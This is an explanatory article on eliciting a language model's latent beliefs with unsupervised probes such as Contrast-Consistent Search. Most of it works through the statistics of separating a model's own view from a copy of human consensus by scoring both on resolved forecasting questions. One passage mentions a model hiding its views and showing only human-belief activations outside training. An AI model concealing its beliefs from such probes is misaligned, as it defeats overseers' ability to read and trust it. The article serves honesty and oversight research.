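# How many resolved questions it takes to tell nearly identical truth candidates apart

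## Why several candidates for what a model holds true can remain

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. The network picks up a good deal of information about the world, but its output does not always reflect that information accurately. It will reproduce human mistakes if it imitates human writing, and if people train it by rating its answers, it may produce wrong answers that look right to the raters. Unsupervised elicitation methods try to avoid this problem by searching inside the network for a representation of truth, without using any examples labeled true or false.

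A search for what a model holds true can return more than one candidate. A capable model may have one representation of whether a statement is true and another of whether well-informed people would call it true. The two will agree on most questions, since well-informed people are mostly right. An obvious way to tell them apart is to take questions about events that haven't happened yet, record the probability each representation gives, and see which was more accurate once the answers are known. How long this takes depends on how often the two differ, and by how much.

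### Features, probes and labels

As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the text that the activations encode, such as its language, its sentiment, or whether the sum in it is right. Many features seem to correspond to a direction in this space, so that the further along it a point lies, the more of the property the text has.

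A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and outputs the probability that some property is present, without changing the model. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

People usually train a probe for truth by marking statements true or false and adjusting the probe's weights until it reproduces those labels. This works well where people know the answers. Where they don't, the labels record what people believe, and nothing in the training distinguishes those beliefs from the truth. If experts label 1,000 statements and get 50 wrong, training will favour a probe that tracks expert opinion, which matches all 1,000 labels, over one that tracks the truth, which matches 950.

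### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train the probe without labels. CCS relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

CCS turns a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair by writing it out once with the answer Yes and once with the answer No. The model processes both texts, and CCS records the activations at the end of each. The activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so to remove the first, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the Yes texts from those of each Yes text, and does the same for the No texts. Most of the remaining difference within a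 pair should then relate to truth.

A linear probe now gives a probability u⁺ that the Yes text is true and a probability u⁻ that the No text is true. At the start its weights are random and these probabilities mean nothing. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the questions:

loss = (u⁺ − (1 − u⁻))² + (min(u⁺, u⁻))²

The first part of the loss, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second part, the confidence term, pushes the smaller of the two probabilities toward zero. With u⁺ = 0.9 and u⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both produces a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, the trained probe averages u⁺ and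 1 − u⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first case.

The loss doesn't determine which end means "true". It stays the same when u⁺ and u⁻ change places, so a probe that gets every question backwards does as well on it as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, which uses one bit of label information per test set. They also sketched a way to do this without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true is false, and the end where that claim lands is the false end. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctive logic of this kind in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

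The results were good enough to attract a lot of attention. Across ten datasets, and averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a linear probe with labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers put a string of absurd answers in front of the questions, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct while CCS held steady. (They were careful about that last result. A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the model may simply have been confused by the unusual input.)

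But answers other than the true ones can also satisfy the loss. For any set of answers to the questions, right or wrong, a sufficiently flexible probe can bring both terms to zero by giving u⁺ = 1 and u⁻ = 0 wherever the chosen answer is yes, and the reverse wherever it is no. A linear probe is less flexible because it can only pick up what the activations already encode along some direction, and it tends to pick up whatever stands out most. Burns and colleagues found that they could drop the loss entirely, take the direction along which the contrast pairs differed most, and still get 70.1%. Scott Emmons, in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argued from comparisons like this one that the logical consistency loss has only a small effect. Results also vary widely between runs, datasets and models, according to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.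 *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method assumes the model's knowledge is the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, which may not be true.

The confidence term penalises uncertainty even where uncertainty is the right response, as it can be for questions about the future. A probe that gives 0.7 to Yes and 0.3 to No is consistent, but the term still adds 0.09 to its loss. Burns and colleagues list calibration and questions without clear-cut answers among the things left to improve. A CCS probe would probably need some correction before anyone could fairly compare its probabilities with a human forecast.

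### The few bits that remain

Collin Burns, the paper's first author, anticipated the problem with human opinion. In 2022 he wrote that if a future model knew far more than people but was still trained to predict human text, it would presumably represent both its own view and "what a human would say", and CCS might find the wrong one. He suspected that models at the time represented only what a human would say. He thought the problem was solvable, for roughly the following reasons.

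A model represents what is useful for its predictions. On an arbitrary question, it may well be useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would think it true, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would. So the number of truth-like features should be small. A modified search could list them all by finding one, then looking for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the list includes the model's own view, identifying it takes very little information. One bit, the answer to a yes/no question, picks one item out of two, and three bits pick one out of eight. Burns usually imagined between one and three bits remaining at this stage, and he thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 perspectives, probably wouldn't make much difference.

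A listing step that requires uncorrelated features would miss the second of two nearly identical candidates, because features that agree on 95% of the questions are strongly correlated on those questions. To find the second candidate, the search would have to run on questions where the two disagree, and someone would have to know which questions those are.

A reader of Burns's argument questioned whether the number of candidates would be small. Suppose a network gave each of d facts its own dimension, with the true statement at +1 and its negation at −1, or the other way round. Any choice of plus and minus signs across the d dimensions would then define a direction along which every statement and its negation have opposite values. There are 2^d such directions, so with a hundred facts it would take a hundred bits of information to single one out. The reader didn't think real networks look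 like this, but he did expect them to encode groups of facts, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects, and these groups could combine in a great many ways. The disagreement is unresolved because nobody has counted the truth-like features of a large model, and having only two candidates is the easiest case in which the problem still arises.

For that case, Burns also proposed a way to identify the model's own view without labels, by checking which feature is confident on questions that only the future model can answer. On these questions, the "what a human would say" feature should be close to 50/50, because people don't know the answer, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident one way or the other.

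A commenter replied that a simulated human might be quite confident in just the cases that matter. People are often sure when they believe they have all the pertinent facts, even if someone has deceived them or they have missed a detail that the model picked up. Burns answered that the test can use any questions, so one can pick those on which people plainly have no opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work, but worried that a model concealing its views might, outside training, produce only the activations that go with a human's beliefs. The feature for the model's own view would then not be there to find.

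Burns's answer seems right if there are only two features and one is a faithful copy of human opinion, because his test will then separate them. But the test measures confidence, and a feature can be confident and wrong. Burns considered that a model might also represent what a misaligned AI system would say, and such a feature would be no less confident on hard questions. A feature that tracked the political slant of a statement could also be fully confident.

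### When something else stands out more than truth

This last possibility is plausible. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which some feature other than truth was prominent and ran a range of methods on them. For this part they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

In one group of experiments, the model saw a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution and had to say which was better. The researchers added a distraction unrelated to correctness. In the first version, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In the second, one solution had extra exclamation marks and question marks. In the third, one solution was in the past or future tense. The researchers tested direct questions to the model,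 prompts containing examples the model had labelled itself, CCS, and a probe along the direction of greatest variation. They also tried a probe trained with labels on a much easier task (which of two numbers is larger), in the hope that it would carry over.

The professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most, with most methods losing more than 10 percentage points compared with the unmodified problems. Most methods stayed within 5 points with the odd punctuation and within 2 with the changed tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, so the methods are more likely to pick it up instead of correctness.

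A second dataset, LIAR, consists of political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's answers followed leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and almost every method's answers still followed leaning more closely than correctness when the prompt was about correctness. Similarly, for comments from news sites, answers tended to follow toxicity more closely than sexual explicitness even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

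The one exception on LIAR was an ensemble, a weighted combination of many probes. The hope, one of two mentioned in the paper's title, was that a combination of 128 or 256 probes would contain the right feature and give it enough weight, even if the single most prominent feature was the wrong one. One method set the weights without labels. It added the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of +1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. Another method gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled task. The ensembles were more robust against some of the distractions, but they did not reliably solve the problem. That isn't very surprising for the first method, because if most of the probes pick up political leaning, agreement among them will reinforce it.

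In another experiment directly relevant to Burns's 50/50 test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, which have no correct answer. A good method should give the mathematics confident scores and the value statements scores near the middle. None of the unsupervised or easy-task methods came close, and their scores for the value statements were spread about as widely as those for the mathematics. These scores came from imperfect probes and prompts, and a clean copy of human opinion might behave better. But anyone relying on a candidate to stay near 50/50 where people have no answer would want to check that it does.

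The professor is a crude version of human consensus. He sides with the correct solution only half the time, so a handful of labelled problems would be enough to show that a probe follows his opinion rather than the truth. Informed human opinion about the world is right far more often, so a feature that tracks it will match the truth on nearly every question anyone can check.

### Two candidates and five questions

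A truth candidate is a feature or probe in a model that gives each question a probability of "true" and might be the model's own view of the truth. Suppose the search has left two candidates, and we don't know which is which. The consensus candidate represents what informed humans would say, and it gives a question probability b. The model-belief candidate represents what the model itself holds true, and it gives the question probability p. A resolved question is a yes/no question about the world whose answer x has become known, with x = 1 for yes and x = 0 for no.

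Here are five invented questions.

| Question | b | p | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank leave its interest rate unchanged in March? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Will the governing party lose the by-election? | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Will the storm still be a hurricane when it reaches land? | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Will the two companies complete their merger by June? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Will the ceasefire last until the end of the month? | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |

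The first four rows don't help in choosing between the candidates, and that includes the merger, where both did equally badly. Only the ceasefire separates them, because the model-belief candidate gave a higher probability to what happened. This is weak evidence in its favor, since both candidates leaned towards yes, and a yes was quite likely even if 0.60 was the better estimate.

One bit is enough to identify the right candidate out of two, as Burns said, but a resolved question may provide far less than one bit. When two candidates give a question the same probability, its outcome carries no information about which of them is right, and when their probabilities differ slightly, it carries very little. Telling two candidates apart may therefore take hundreds of questions, or many thousands, depending on how close the candidates are.

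No one appears to have published a test that extracts two truth candidates from a model's internal features, collects their probabilities on open questions, and scores both once the questions resolve. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of forecasters (people, prediction markets, and language models that state their probabilities), which raise the same statistical problem.

Using that evidence requires a simplification, because the consensus candidate only approximates the forecasts that people publish. It is the model's picture of informed opinion, which may be out of date or may be closer to the view of an average commentator than to that of a good forecasting group, and the probe that reads it will add some error. The simplest calculation leaves out these differences and takes b to be equal to the published human forecast. If b is really that forecast plus random error, it will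 score worse on average, and the consensus candidate will be easier to beat than the humans.

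## How much one resolved question can tell

The ceasefire lasted. The model-belief candidate had given that outcome a probability of 0.75 and the consensus candidate 0.60, so it was 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 times as probable under the first candidate as under the second. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. By the law of likelihood, an observation favours whichever hypothesis gave it the higher probability, and the ratio measures how strongly. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers, 2022) lists some conventional verbal scales for these ratios. On the statistician Richard Royall's scale, a ratio between 4 and 8 is weak evidence and strong evidence starts at 8. Harold Jeffreys considered a ratio between 1 and 3 worth no more than a bare mention.

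It is easier to work with the logarithm of the ratio. Taken to base 2, it gives the evidence in bits:

evidence = log₂(p/b) if the answer is yes, and log₂((1 − p)/(1 − b)) if it is no.

A positive number favours the model-belief candidate and a negative one favours the consensus candidate. One bit means that one candidate gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. The ceasefire provided 0.32 bits.

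The 0.32 bits of evidence from the ceasefire question is also the difference between the two candidates' log scores. A candidate's log score on a question is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. The consensus candidate scored 0.74 bits and the model-belief candidate scored 0.42. Other scoring rules also reward honest probabilities, but Du (2020) points out in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that only the log score is consistent with likelihoods and Bayesian inference.

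### Adding the evidence to prior odds

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If we start with no preference between the candidates, the ceasefire moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.25:1 in favor of the model-belief candidate, which is a probability of 56%.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, written during the Second World War, illustrated the method with a man who died in bed. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1:4, or −2 bits. Dying in bed is 8/3 times as likely among men who die of heart failure as among other men, having a father who died of heart failure is 2.4 times as likely, and having a bedroom on the ground floor is 10 times as likely. (Turing admitted that his facts were "no doubt hopelessly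 inaccurate".) The three ratios multiply to 64, or 6 bits. Adding the prior's −2 bits gives 4 bits, or odds of 16:1 in favour of heart failure. Turing counted in decibans, each about a third of a bit.

Two good forecasters usually give much smaller ratios. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) reproduces the win probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas betting odds gave the Washington Nationals for each game of baseball's 2019 World Series. The last column below is the evidence in favour of FiveThirtyEight, calculated from those figures.

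| Game | FiveThirtyEight | Vegas odds | Nationals won? | Evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 34.9% | Yes | +0.12 |
| 2 | 41.0% | 37.7% | Yes | +0.12 |
| 3 | 52.7% | 41.0% | No | −0.32 |
| 4 | 58.7% | 50.7% | No | −0.26 |
| 5 | 37.3% | 33.7% | No | −0.08 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 37.4% | Yes | +0.11 |
| 7 | 48.5% | 43.1% | Yes | +0.17 |

After five games the total was −0.41 bits, and the last two raised it to −0.13. That puts the odds at about 1.09:1 in favour of the betting market, so the seven games gave almost no evidence about which forecaster was better.

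Adding the bits in this way assumes that the questions would be independent if either candidate were right. *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* warns that when forecast errors are correlated, the sum of the log scores may no longer match the proper likelihood.

The total can point to the wrong candidate, but it rarely does so strongly. Suppose the consensus probabilities are exactly right. The likelihood ratio in favour of the other candidate on any question then averages b × p/b + (1 − b) × (1 − p)/(1 − b) = 1, and so does the product of the ratios over many independent questions. Because this product is never negative and averages 1, it has at most a 1/8 chance of reaching 8, which is 3 bits of evidence for the wrong candidate. The chance of reaching 10 bits is at most 1/1,024. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis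 Testing* (2024) describes the general form of this result, the universal bound, and notes that it fails if the model of the data is wrong.

In practice neither candidate's probabilities will be exactly right. Turing made a similar point about his own calculations, which compared two theories of a cipher when there were endless others. Heavy odds for one candidate mean that its forecasts were better than the other's, though they may still be poor. The odds help identify the model's own view only if we expect that view to be the better forecast. That expectation is reasonable for a model with more knowledge than people have, and much less reasonable for other models.

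### The average before the answer is known

Suppose the consensus candidate gives a question a 0.70 probability of resolving yes and the model-belief candidate gives it 0.95. A yes then favors the model-belief candidate by log₂(0.95/0.70) = 0.44 bits. A no favors the consensus candidate by log₂(0.30/0.05) = 2.58 bits, because the consensus candidate assigns no six times the probability that the model-belief candidate does.

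To find the average we need the true chance, q, which is the probability of a yes given everything that could be known when the candidates gave their forecasts. If the model-belief candidate has it right and q = 0.95, the average is 0.95 × 0.44 − 0.05 × 2.58 = +0.29 bits. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from b:

D(p‖b) = p log₂(p/b) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − b))

On average, a resolved question provides evidence in favour of the candidate that has the true chance, and the amount depends on which candidate that is. If the consensus candidate is right and q = 0.70, a question provides an average of 0.47 bits in its favour, because the overconfident rival has a large loss 30% of the time.

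One can also think of the ratio as the result of a bet, as *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) recommends. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds at the consensus probabilities, and a gambler puts 95% of her money on yes and the other 5% on no. A yes multiplies her money by 0.95/0.70 = 1.36, and a no divides it by 6. If her probabilities are right, her money typically grows by 22% per bet over a long run of such bets, which is equivalent to 0.29 bits per bet. Any single bet is mostly luck, though, because the evidence from one such question has a standard deviation of 0.66 bits, more than twice its average.

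The average falls quickly as the candidates get closer. For small gaps it is roughly

0.72 × (p − b)² / (b(1 − b))

so halving the gap quarters the evidence. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains where the square comes from. A forecaster gets the best possible expected score by stating the true chance. At that point the expected score is flat, so a small departure in either direction costs almost nothing. With b = 0.70 and p = 0.75, a question provides on average 0.009 bits if p is right. The gap is a fifth of what it was in the last example and the evidence is about a thirtieth.

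Because of the b(1 − b) in the denominator, the same gap provides more information near 0 or 1. If the higher figure is right, a question provides 0.007 bits on average when the candidates give 0.50 and 0.55, and 0.024 bits when they give 0.90 and 0.95. Near 0 or 1, the gap is a larger fraction of the unlikely outcome's probability. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the probability of a no, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 reduces it by only a tenth.

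If neither candidate has the true chance, the average evidence is D(q‖b) − D(q‖p), which favours the candidate with the smaller divergence. That is not always the candidate whose probability is nearer to q. Suppose the true chance is 0.90, the consensus candidate gives 0.70 and the model-belief candidate gives 0.99. The model-belief candidate is off by only 0.09, compared with 0.20 for the consensus candidate, but the evidence favours the consensus candidate by 0.04 bits on average. When the answer is no, which happens one time in ten, the model-belief candidate loses 4.9 bits, nearly ten times what it gains from a yes. A CCS probe that found the model's own view could therefore still lose to the consensus if nobody had corrected its overconfidence.

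### The most a rival could gain

However good a question is, a rival can assign a probability of at most 1 to what happened, so its likelihood ratio over the consensus candidate can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that the consensus candidate assigned. In bits, this maximum is the consensus candidate's log score.

| Probability the consensus candidate gave to what happened | Most a rival can gain (bits) |
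|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 |
| 0.95 | 0.074 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.32 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 |

If the consensus candidate gives an event a 95% probability and it happens, a perfect oracle gains only 0.074 bits over the candidate. If the event doesn't happen, the oracle gains 4.32 bits, nearly sixty times as much. These maximum gains add up over a set of questions, so the consensus candidate's total log score is the most evidence the set can provide for any rival. For example, if the candidate gives 95% to each of a hundred events and 95 of them happen, its total log score is 95 × 0.074 + 5 × 4.32 = 28.6 bits, and three quarters of that comes from the five events that didn't happen.

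This limit is useful because we can calculate it without having the rival. If the published forecasts on a set of questions have a total log score of 2 bits, no feature in any model could beat them on those questions by more than 4:1, so there's no point in running the comparison to find strong evidence for a rival.

A realistic rival will fall well short of the ceiling. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (Johnson, 2013) considers a trial in which 12 of 30 patients respond to a new treatment, when the standard treatment works for 25%. Among rivals that give every patient the same probability of responding, the best fit to this result is 12/30, or 40%. It beats the 25% hypothesis by a factor of about 5, or 2.3 bits. A rival that correctly gave each patient a probability of 0 or 1 would have beaten it by the full ceiling of 31.5 bits, about 14 times as much.

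Even the rate of 40% has an unfair advantage if someone chose it after seeing the results. Once the results are known, anyone can reach the ceiling by claiming that the rival would have given probability 1 to everything that happened. *The Language of Betting* requires the gambler to declare her bet before the outcome is known and calls it cheating to pretend she could have used knowledge she didn't have. The same rule has to apply to probes, because if researchers try many and keep the one that best fits the resolved questions, its likelihood ratio on those questions overstates the evidence for it.

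### Questions on which the consensus was right

A resolved question can provide little information when the consensus candidate was confident and right, which might suggest that a question is informative only if the human consensus got it wrong.

The rule does hold in one case, when both candidates answer only yes or no, with complete certainty, and the rival is never wrong. When the consensus candidate is right, the two agree and the question provides no evidence. The first time it is wrong, it has given probability 0 to something that happened, so its log score is infinite and that one question rules it out. MacKay compares such a forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

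But actual candidates give probabilities, and the rival makes mistakes too. In the example with 0.70 and 0.95, the rule is exactly backwards. The model-belief candidate gains when the answer is yes, even though the consensus candidate was also on the right side. When the answer is no, both are on the wrong side, and the model-belief candidate loses more because it was more confident.

A rival also loses ground when it departs from a consensus that was right. If the consensus candidate gives yes a probability of 0.95, the rival gives it 0.05 and the answer is yes, the question favours the consensus candidate by 4.25 bits. The ceiling of 0.074 bits limits only what the rival could have gained. Its possible loss depends on its own log score and has no upper limit. This helps in telling two unlabelled features apart, because learning that one of them is wrong when it departs from informed opinion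 is as useful as learning that it is right.

On some questions the consensus candidate gives a probability of 50%. It can't be on the wrong side of these, but a rival can still gain up to 1 bit on it from each one. If a rival gives 0.90 and that probability is correct, it gains 0.85 bits when the answer is yes and loses 2.32 when it is no, for an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Burns's 50/50 test uses questions of this kind, and waiting for their outcomes would add a check on whether a candidate's confidence was justified.

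Candidates that favor the same answer with different confidence can also be told apart, though each question usually provides little evidence. If the consensus candidate gives 0.90 and the model-belief candidate 0.95, each yes provides only 0.08 bits, but these add up over many questions. Crossing the 50% line has no special effect in the calculation. Against a consensus of 0.70, a rival that correctly gives 0.40 gains an average of 0.28 bits per question, about the same as the 0.29 gained by a rival that correctly gives 0.95. A count of questions on which the candidates gave different answers would include only the first case.

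So the rule is best used as a rough guide to where a rival can make large gains over a confident consensus. To make such gains, the rival must have predicted at least some of the cases where the consensus was confident and wrong.

### Surprises that were only chance

The second requirement, that the candidates give different probabilities, is easy to overlook. If both give 95% to an event and it fails to happen, each takes a penalty of 4.32 bits. A better-informed rival might have avoided that penalty, but because it is the same for both candidates, it doesn't help us decide which of them to believe.

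It may not even be an embarrassment. Events with a true chance of 95% fail one time in twenty. MacKay separates a forecaster's score into a part that comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, a part that is luck, and a penalty for departing from the true chance. Luck averages out to zero, so the expected log score of the consensus candidate is

H(q) + D(q‖b)

where H(q), the entropy, is the expected log score of a forecaster who knows the true chance. MacKay calls this imaginary forecaster the savant. With q = 0.95 even the savant scores 0.286 bits a question on average. If the consensus candidate gives 0.95 as well, the second term is zero and no rival can expect to gain anything from its failures. A rival might have given a lower probability to one that failed, but it would lose more than it gained over a long run of such questions.

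On a different question, the consensus candidate might give 0.95 when the true chance is only 0.50, because people have missed something that the model picked up. Relative to it, a model-belief candidate that gives 0.50 gains 3.32 bits if the event fails and loses 0.93 if it happens, for an average gain of 1.20. The failure would surprise people, but it could have been at least partly foreseen. The event still has an even chance of happening, and if it does, the better forecast scores worse.

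You can't tell from a single failure which kind it was, or from the consensus candidate's overall record. Suppose each of the hundred events to which it gives 95% has a true chance of 95%. Now suppose instead that 90 of them have a true chance of 99% and the other ten 59%, and people can't tell which are which. In both cases, the expected number of failures is five and the expected log score is 28.6 bits. The consensus candidate is also calibrated in both, because events to which it gives 95% happen 95% of the time.

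In the first version, a rival can gain none of those 28.6 bits on average. In the second, a rival that assigns the true chances gains an average of 11.6 bits, enough for odds of about 3,000:1, and most of that comes from the ten doubtful events. A rival that could identify only some of the ten would gain less. The gain depends on how predictable human errors are and on whether the model predicts them, and neither can be determined from a count of how often the consensus was wrong.

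## Comparing two candidates by their scores

To find out whether a rival predicted the consensus candidate's errors, we have to score both candidates on the same questions. We could use the log score, but forecasters more often use the Brier score, (p − x)², the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome x. It ranges from 0 for a forecast that was certain and right to 1 for one that was certain and wrong, so lower is better. On the ceasefire question, the consensus candidate's 0.60 scores 0.16 and the model-belief candidate's 0.75 scores 0.0625.

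### Scores that reward the true chance

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true chance, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. A question with true chance q resolves yes with probability q, so the expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q, and the second doesn't depend on p. The expected log score, H(q) + D(q‖p), also has an unavoidable part, H(q), and a penalty for missing the true chance, D(q‖p).

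Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. Choe and Ramdas give the absolute difference between p and x as an example. If the true chance is 0.70, an honest forecast of 0.70 has an expected absolute difference of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected difference of only 0.30, so a probe that exaggerates would beat a calibrated one. They also list the zero-one score, which records only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it scores 0.60 and 0.75 the same, so the ceasefire question wouldn't help tell the candidates apart.

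Scores that depend on the other forecasts are also risky, though they might appeal if a search returns more than two candidates. Seismologists have used one such score, the parimutuel gambling score, to rank earthquake forecasts. A forecast gains points if it gave the outcome a higher probability than the average forecast did, and the forecasts that gave a lower probability lose those points. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that this score is proper for two forecasts but not for three or more. With three or more, a forecast can gain by moving away from the average and past the true chance.

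Scoring each forecast separately against a fixed reference model is no better. In one calculation, Serafini and colleagues used 10,000 map cells, each with a true chance of 0.001, and a reference forecast of five times the true chance. This version of the score almost never picked the correct forecast over a rival a third as high, and picked the rival 33% of the time. The Brier and log scores avoid this problem because a candidate's score depends only on its own forecast and the outcome.

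### The difference on one question

To compare the two candidates on a question, subtract the model-belief candidate's Brier score from the consensus candidate's:

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = (b − p)(b + p − 2x)

A positive number favours the model-belief candidate. For the ceasefire it is 0.0975.

Before the answer is known, x is the only uncertain quantity, and its average is q. The mean of the difference is therefore

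(b − q)² − (p − q)²

The unavoidable part, q(1 − q), was the same for both candidates and has cancelled. For the variance, note that x appears only once on the right of the first formula, multiplied by −2(b − p). A yes/no outcome has variance q(1 − q), so the variance of the difference is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Serafini and colleagues derive the mean and variance in the same way for any score of a yes/no forecast.

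Both formulas give zero when b = p, so questions on which the candidates agree add no noise to the comparison, even when the answers are surprising.

When the candidates differ, the noise on a single question is usually much larger than the signal. Suppose the model-belief candidate's 0.75 was the true chance of the ceasefire lasting. The score difference is +0.0975 if the question resolves yes and −0.2025 if it resolves no, so its mean is 0.0225 and its standard deviation is 0.13, almost six times as large.

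### Why the comparison should be paired

Averaging each candidate's scores separately and checking whether the margins of error overlap would waste most of the data.

Suppose the two candidates assign probabilities to 1,000 independent questions. On 950 of them, both assign 0.80, which is the true chance. On the other 50, the true chance is 0.60. The model-belief candidate assigns 0.60 to these, while the consensus candidate still assigns 0.80. The table shows the expected average Brier scores and how much each figure would vary by chance.

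| | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus candidate's average score | 0.166 | 0.0077 |
| Model-belief candidate's average score | 0.164 | 0.0074 |
| Difference, treating the averages as unrelated | 0.002 | 0.0107 |
| Difference, taken question by question | 0.002 | 0.0014 |

The last two rows have the same expected difference, but the noise is nearly eight times smaller in the paired comparison. Unrelated averages would need about 60 times as many questions to reach the same precision.

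The two candidates' average scores go up and down together. If an unusual number of the 950 shared questions resolve no, both averages worsen by exactly the same amount. Each candidate's margin of error includes this shared luck, but it has no effect on the difference between them. In general, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and here the correlation between the two averages is 0.98. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the paired variance can fall to zero if the scores are perfectly correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing question-level differences when comparing models.

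An edge of 0.002 is small compared with the usual differences between forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites scores from an earlier benchmark that range from 0.096 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, to 0.136 for a leading 2024 language model that couldn't see the crowd's forecast.

Pairing requires both candidates to answer the same questions, but human forecasters often choose what to forecast. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) warns that users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, can get low Brier scores by choosing easy questions, so it adjusts each score for the average and spread of scores on that question. Probes don't have this problem, since one can run both probes on every question.

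Even with pairing, it takes many resolved questions to separate forecasters of similar accuracy. When Choe and Ramdas extended the comparison of FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas odds to 25,165 baseball games, the betting odds scored better, but this was clear only from about the 10,000th game.

### When the edge equals the mean squared gap

The edge is the expected amount by which one candidate's average Brier score beats the other's. For the model-belief candidate, it is the average of (b − q)² − (p − q)² over the questions. We can't calculate this because we don't know the true chances, q. But if p = q on every question, the second term is zero and the edge equals the average of (p − b)², the mean squared gap (usually written D). This depends only on the two sets of forecasts, so we can calculate it before any question resolves.

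The model-belief candidate doesn't have to know every true chance for this to hold. The paired difference can also be written as

(p − b)² + 2(b − p)(p − x)

The second part averages to zero if the model-belief candidate is calibrated given both forecasts, meaning that among the questions with any given pair of forecasts b and p, the share that resolves yes is p.

Comparing two candidates by their scores is more demanding than checking ordinary calibration. Suppose the model-belief candidate gives 0.70 to 200 questions and 140 of them resolve yes, so it is perfectly calibrated. The consensus candidate gives 0.80 to half of these questions and 0.60 to the other half. The mean squared gap between the two candidates' probabilities is 0.01, but which candidate scores better depends on how the yes answers are split between the two halves.

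| Yes answers where b = 0.80 | Yes answers where b = 0.60 | Average lead of the model-belief candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | +0.01 |
| 75 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0 |
| 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −0.01 |

The model-belief candidate is right to ignore the consensus candidate's distinction between the two halves in the top row, where it is worthless, but misses a real distinction in the bottom row. The model-belief candidate's calibration record is identical in all three cases. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, developed tests for cross-calibration, which judges each forecaster in light of what the others forecast, and proved that it is a stronger requirement than calibration alone.

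If the true chance lies a fraction w of the way from b to p, the model-belief candidate's expected lead on that question is (2w − 1)(p − b)². The middle row is one case of this rule. The lead is the full squared gap if w = 1, half of it if w = 3/4, and zero if the truth is halfway between b and p. It is larger than the squared gap if w > 1, which means the candidate moved away from the consensus in the right direction but not far enough.

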